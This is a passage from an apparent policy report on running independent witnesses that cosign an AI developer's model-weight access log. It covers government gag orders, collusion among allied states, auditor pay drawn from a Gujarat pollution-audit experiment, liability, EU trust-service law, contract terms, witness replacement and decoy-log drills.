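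A gag order is less useful to a government if the evidence is already public. Each witness could automatically post a hash of every checkpoint it receives, including those it refuses, on websites in several countries. The reader could check the hashes against its own checkpoints, but the public couldn't work out the log's size from them as long as the entries contain random values. Posting on a fixed schedule would also hide changes in activity. A later order couldn't withdraw hashes that others had copied, and a government with a stolen key couldn't convincingly backdate a cosignature if that day's list lacked the matching hash. The government could still order the witness to stop posting, but readers would see the gap.

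Everyone should agree in advance on how to treat a gap in a witness's output. They could agree that after 24 hours without a cosignature or a posted hash, the reader will treat that witness as possibly under orders, contact the other witnesses and examine every recent export, whatever explanation the witness gives. Because the response is the same for a broken disk and a secret order, the witness doesn't have to say which it was. This is safest when the order itself causes the gap. If the operator deliberately goes silent as a signal, a court might treat that as breaking the gag order.

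### When allied states act together

Witnesses in different countries offer little protection if their governments cooperate. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades in the Five Eyes alliance. These countries had four seats on the earlier seven-seat panel, even after the developer replaced two US members: two American, one British and one Canadian. Together they could obtain 11 cosignatures, one more than the 10 needed for two conflicting versions of the log.

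States can also cooperate outside formal alliances. The CIA and West German intelligence ran the Swiss company Crypto AG together for more than 20 years, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993. A witness based in Switzerland is therefore not automatically neutral.

The Apple case is evidence on the other side. The United States, Britain's closest ally, publicly opposed the notice because it would have exposed Americans' data, and seems to have got it narrowed. This may not carry over to model weights, since the United States might object strongly to British access to a US developer's model but willingly help Britain copy a Chinese one. The developer should therefore ask which governments would want the same weights, as well as which are allies.

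Each extra government also adds officials and lawyers who know the secret. The leak of Apple's notice suggests that this matters, though operations that never leaked can't be counted.

A panel would need 13 witnesses and a quorum of nine to withstand four cooperating members and keep running without them. An easier change is to replace the British and Canadian members with, say, a Swiss foundation and an Indian university, which leaves the alliance with two seats.

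If neither is possible, the developer can keep the seven witnesses and the gate's quorum of five, but have a reader outside the alliance require signatures from all seven each day. The gate's version of the log must carry at least one signature from a witness that the alliance doesn't control. That witness will never sign a conflicting version for the reader, so the reader will notice the missing signature and can telephone the witness to ask why. The weights may be gone by then, but the alliance could hide the transfer for only about a day.

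## Paying witnesses, making them liable and replacing them

A witness outside the reach of the developer's government may still depend on the developer for money. In most industries, the company that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The best experimental evidence on how to change this comes from audits of polluting factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

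*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the cost of doing one properly, so auditors were probably skipping measurements.

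The study covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the usual costs and a small profit.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
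- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but only 41% did in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors signing up.

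Average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with more truthful auditors, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Because the four changes were tested as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether the plants would have paid into it.

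### What carries over to a witness

A cosigning server makes no judgements, so random assignment and pay for accuracy would do little to improve its routine work. The operator still decides whether to pay for night cover and whether to report a conflict, and the lesson about price applies to both. If the fee doesn't cover an on-call engineer, the witness probably won't have one.

A reader's job is much closer to a pollution auditor's, because she has to judge whether a doubtful copy of a model was routine. A second reader could re-examine a random fifth of the entries she passed. If the first reader had wrongly passed ten improper accesses in a year, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was in the sample. For a single improper access the chance is only 20%, so the second reader should check every export of weights and sample the rest. Any bonus should reward agreement with the second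 reader, as in Gujarat, because paying for each alarm would encourage false alarms.

Random assignment is hard while there are so few candidates. As a compromise, the developer could propose ten suitable cosigners and let an outside body draw seven, discarding any draw in which more than two share a controller.

### Direct fees, pooled funds, public money and free service

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that AI developers set the terms of outside evaluation whether or not they pay for it. Evaluators have a conflict of interest if the developer pays them, and little incentive to do the work if it invites them in without pay.

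Direct fees are the easiest to arrange, but they let the developer punish a witness for raising an alarm by not renewing its contract. Paying a year in advance, with no refund if the witness is dismissed, would weaken that threat. The fee must never depend on what the witness finds, a condition GovAI also sets for evaluators. Illinois' SB 315, which GovAI lists among existing requirements, makes large frontier developers hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The developer is therefore still the customer, as in the old Gujarat system. As of early December 2026, none of the frontier AI bills before Congress had become law.

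A pooled fund would separate the developer from the witness and could be cheaper, because one witness can serve many logs. Suppose a witness with proper night cover costs $300,000 a year. Seven would cost $2.1 million, which five developers could share at $420,000 each. But if the fund's managers could stop paying any witness that annoyed the members, they would control the whole panel. They should therefore commit to flat fees for several years and have no say over appointments.

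Public money would free a witness from relying on the industry but make it dependent on a government. A nonprofit that gets most of its income from one state should count towards that state's two seats. A levy on developers would give ministers less influence than an annual grant if the law required the government to pass the money on in fixed amounts.

Free service creates no financial tie, but it usually comes without guarantees. Google warns that it may withdraw or reset its development witnesses, or change their keys, at any time without notice. Anyone who wants guaranteed service has to negotiate it with Google's team. Unpaid witnesses could be useful extras for the reader, but the gate's quorum should not depend on them.

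### Liability for each kind of failure

No court is known to have ruled on a transparency-log witness, so the claims in this table rest on general principles of contract and negligence.

| Failure | Likely claimant and claim | Workable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a false history | A reader, insurer or regulator that relied on it, for a false statement; the developer, for breach of contract | Immediate suspension; capped damages for carelessness, uncapped for deliberate falsehood |
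| Losing the signing key | The developer, for breach of contract | The cost of replacing the key, with a larger sum if the witness reported the loss late |
| Failing to report a conflict | The developer, or anyone the agreement names as a recipient of alarms, for breach of contract | A fixed sum agreed in advance |
| Leaking the log's size or timing | The developer, for breach of confidence | A court order to stop, and proven losses up to a cap |
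| Going offline | The developer, for breach of contract | A lower fee, then replacement |

Signing a false history could do the most damage, but a claimant would struggle to prove that any one witness caused the harm. On the seven-seat panel, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions of the log, and each could argue that its own signature made no difference. The agreement should therefore treat every signature on a false history as a breach, whether or not a loss follows. If the developer created the two versions, it has no fair claim, and only those it misled should be able to recover damages.

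A witness that stays silent can similarly argue that a warning after an hour would not have saved the weights if the thief had finished within half an hour. A fixed sum avoids that dispute, but it must not make silence the cheaper choice. A witness that would owe $100,000 for missing a conflict, and might face a $10 million claim for spoiling a product launch with a false alarm, has a reason to say nothing. The developer should therefore promise not to sue over any alarm raised in good faith.

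Witnesses should bear little liability for outages. If a closed gate left $2 million worth of computing idle every hour, a six-hour outage would cost $12 million, or 40 years of a witness's fees at $300,000 a year. No sensible nonprofit would accept that risk. The developer can guard against outages more cheaply by setting a quorum that can still be met when two witnesses are absent.

### Suing auditors, governments and nonprofits

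The developer can sue a witness under their contract, but an insurer or customer may have no contract with the witness. Courts have long limited what auditors owe to outsiders. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's accounts were not liable in negligence to a lender who relied on those accounts, though the lender could still claim fraud. Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result for an investor who had bought shares in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Many US states let a limited group of people sue if the auditor knew they would rely on the work.

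By analogy, a witness would probably owe little to the general public but might owe a duty to an insurer named in the agreement. The agreement should list the bodies entitled to rely on cosignatures and state that a cosignature doesn't guarantee the weights are safe.

Governments are harder to sue. The US Federal Tort Claims Act permits many negligence claims against the United States but excludes claims based on misrepresentation, and a false cosignature would naturally be described as misrepresentation. A developer might still sue over a paid contract. US agencies also generally can't promise unlimited indemnities, because federal law bars them from committing money that Congress has not provided. A government may claim immunity in another country's courts, although commercial activity is a common exception. Suspending a government witness is therefore more realistic than recovering damages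 from it.

A nonprofit has the opposite problem, since the legal costs of one lawsuit could close it even if it won. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the legal threats that researchers risk when they probe AI models, and the resulting calls for a safe harbour. A developer's promise not to sue its witness should come with an indemnity against claims by others, such as a customer who says an alarm ruined a deal. The developer might refuse to pay during a dispute with the witness, so the money should be in an account that an outside trustee controls, or come from insurance that the witness's fee covers. Neither the promise nor the indemnity should protect a witness that knowingly signs a false history.

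### Whether a witness could qualify under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), as amended by Regulation 2024/1183, covers "trust services" such as electronic signatures, time stamps and ledgers. A provider can apply for qualified status, which brings closer supervision and gives some of its records more weight in court.

Qualified status also changes who must prove fault. A person who suffers a loss because an ordinary provider broke the rules must prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider is qualified, a court presumes fault unless the provider proves otherwise. Any provider can limit its liability by telling customers in advance which uses its service does not cover, as long as outsiders can recognise those limits. Member states must also set the maximum fine for companies at €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever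 is higher, or above that.

But the regulation may not apply to witnesses. It excludes services used only within a closed system agreed on by a defined set of participants, and an access log with a named developer, gate, reader and panel seems to be such a system. The exclusion would be less certain to apply if insurers or regulators outside the agreement also relied on the cosignatures.

A ledger qualifies only if one or more qualified providers create and manage it. Courts then presume that its records are intact and in the right order. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2531, of December 2025, covers the technical standards. A witness doesn't create or manage the access log, so its cosignature can't turn the log into a qualified ledger. The developer would have to become a qualified provider itself or hire one to run the log. Even then, courts would not presume that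 the entries were true or that none were missing.

Qualified time stamps are a closer fit. A dated cosignature is evidence that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, which is roughly how the regulation defines an electronic time stamp. For the cosignature to qualify, the witness would need supervised status and an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time. A court would then presume that the date was right and the checkpoint unaltered. The presumption would not cover the witness's statement that the log had only grown, but the consistency proof can establish that by itself.

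An ordinary time-stamping company can't replace a witness, because it would stamp both versions of a split log without comparing them. But having it stamp one cosigned checkpoint a day would make it harder to backdate the log with stolen keys.

Qualified status is expensive for a body that signs only a few hashes. Providers pay for an audit at least every two years, and they must have enough money or insurance to meet claims. They also need a plan for closing down and must give the supervisor three months' notice before they do. A US or Japanese witness would have equivalent status only under an EU decision or international agreement. A developer could instead copy the duties it wants into its contract with the witness.

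### The working contract

The terms below are a starting point for a cosigner. A reader would need much stricter confidentiality.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Response time | A reply to 99% of requests within five seconds; at most 7.2 hours of downtime in 30 days; an engineer on the case within 15 minutes of an alarm |
| Key custody | The witness generates and keeps its key on its own premises, gives nobody a copy, and reports any suspected theft within an hour |
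| Stored record | No resets; after a failure, the witness compares its record with those of the other witnesses before signing again |
| Notice of a conflict | An automatic message to the reader, the other witnesses and the named outside body at the same moment |
| Publication | After 24 hours, the witness may publish the conflicting checkpoints without the developer's consent |
| Exit | Six months' notice, and continued service until a replacement has signed for 30 days |
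| Dismissal | A written reason and the outside body's agreement; one seat at a time |

The ban on resets matters because a witness that has lost its record treats the log as new. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, it then accepts an empty proof and signs whatever history it receives. A careless repair could therefore lead a witness to sign a rewritten history, just as a bribe could.

Deadlines protect the witness as well as the developer. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) used an automated prover to test whether a log would always confirm that it held a certificate that a browser had accepted. Even for honest logs, this was guaranteed only after the deadline by which a log promises to publish, so a certificate missing before then proves nothing. A missing cosignature should likewise count as a breach only after the agreed time.

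The right to publish should cover the two signed checkpoints and a short factual statement. GovAI recommends that agreements also preserve whistleblowing rights and explain what happens if a court or agency demands information. When the law allows, a witness should tell the developer and the reader about such a demand at the same time, since the developer may have arranged the demand.

The terms on dismissal are the hardest to enforce. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for outside supervision of AI companies, warns that a contract is weakest when most is at stake, because the company can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. It suggests making supervision a condition of getting investment, insurance and computing power. For an access log, the developer's insurance policy could require a full panel of witnesses, and each witness could notify the insurer as soon as it received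 a dismissal letter.

The gate can enforce part of the agreement by accepting a new list of witnesses only if five of the current seven have signed it. This would prevent managers from quickly replacing the panel. To keep the witnesses from entrenching themselves, the outside body needs a separate power to remove one that fails repeatedly, after a delay long enough for the others to object.

### Replacing a witness without breaking old proofs

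Organisations that only cosign don't need regular rotation, since a witness that has followed the log for five years can vouch for more of its history than a newcomer. Rotating readers involves the trade-off GovAI describes. It limits the friendships that make people lenient, but new analysts must learn the developer's systems. The developer could stagger the changes so that half the team always has at least a year's experience. Rotation is also not enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows.

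When a witness leaves, the developer can follow the Sigsum rule that Rudberg describes and issue a new policy instead of editing the old one. For example, if policy 1 lists seven witnesses and one leaves, the developer would keep policy 1 unchanged and issue policy 2.

1. The new witness starts from a checkpoint that the old panel has signed, so that it doesn't accept an invented history at first contact.
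2. Old and new witnesses sign side by side for 30 days. The gate ignores the newcomer's signatures for now. This causes no errors, because *tlog checkpoint*, the specification for checkpoints, tells software to ignore signatures it doesn't recognise.
3. The developer publishes policy 2, and five members of the old panel sign it. The log records its hash and the entry number at which it takes effect.
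4. From that entry onwards, the gate accepts only policy 2. Anyone checking an older checkpoint uses policy 1, which the developer keeps unchanged.
5. The departing witness hands over its records and destroys its key in front of an auditor.

The changeover is risky if the gate still follows policy 1 while the reader has moved to policy 2. Under a single policy, any two quorums of five out of seven share at least three witnesses. If the developer replaces one seat, only six witnesses appear in both policies. The gate could have signatures from the departing witness and four of those six, and the reader from the newcomer and four of the six. These quorums might share only two witnesses, so the panel could withstand one dishonest member instead of two. Replacing two seats at once reduces the guaranteed overlap to one witness. Replacing three reduces it to none, so an intruder could split the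 log even if every witness were honest.

The developer should therefore change one seat at a time. During the changeover, the reader should also require a quorum under both the old and new policies, which restores the usual overlap whichever policy the gate is using.

If a witness's key is stolen, the gate stops counting that witness at once but still requires five signatures, now from the remaining six. The developer must not lower the quorum in response, or a thief could weaken the panel by stealing keys. Policy 1 stays unchanged, and a separate dated notice records the theft. Readers can still trust cosignatures they saved before the theft, but should reject any that first appear after it, because the thief can put any date on a forgery.

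### A drill with an inconsistent checkpoint

Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* offers a simple automatic test that sends a witness the same one-entry checkpoint each time and checks for a fresh, valid signature. This finds servers that have stopped working, but a faulty witness that signed everything would pass. The developer can only learn whether a witness will refuse by sending it something it should refuse.

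Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

The developer can't safely use the real log for this drill. *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log to sign inconsistent checkpoints, and doing so would create permanent evidence of misconduct that an enemy could reuse. The developer should run a decoy log with its own name and key. If the developer pads both logs to the same schedule, a witness can't tell them apart by their growth. The gate must reject the decoy, and a conflict signed with the real log's key must never count as a drill, because an intruder could then dismiss a genuine alarm as an exercise.

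The outside body chooses the date and tells the reader which log is the decoy, but not the witnesses. Suppose a witness last signed the decoy at 7,000 entries. The developer prepares versions A and B, which are identical up to that point and then differ. It gets the witness to sign A at 7,014 entries and then makes four more requests:

| Request | The witness passes if |
|---|---|
| Version B at 7,014 entries | It refuses, and both signed checkpoints reach every named recipient within a minute |
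| Version B at 7,028 entries, with a proof that starts from B's own history | It refuses, raises an alarm and keeps the request as evidence |
| Version A at 7,028 entries, with a proof from 7,000, as if a reply had been lost | It replies that its record stands at 7,014 and raises no alarm |
| Version A at 7,028 entries, with a correct proof from 7,014 | It signs within five seconds |

An engineer must also respond within 15 minutes at any hour, and the witness must still be able to produce the evidence a week later. The outside body announces the drill within the 24-hour limit on publication.

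Once a year, the developer could test the whole panel by sending version A first to four witnesses and version B first to the other three. Neither version should collect five signatures. After any drill, the witnesses know which log was the decoy, so the developer should start a new pair of logs before the next drill. Operators of certificate logs already open new logs for each year or half-year. The first entry in the new access log should record the final root of the old log.

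A witness that signs both versions should lose its vote at once, until someone finds the cause. A late alarm is less serious. The witness could repeat the drill within 30 days and be replaced if it fails again. The developer's own systems need testing too. The outside body could offer the gate one checkpoint with only four valid signatures and another with a fifth from a retired key, and the gate should stay shut both times.
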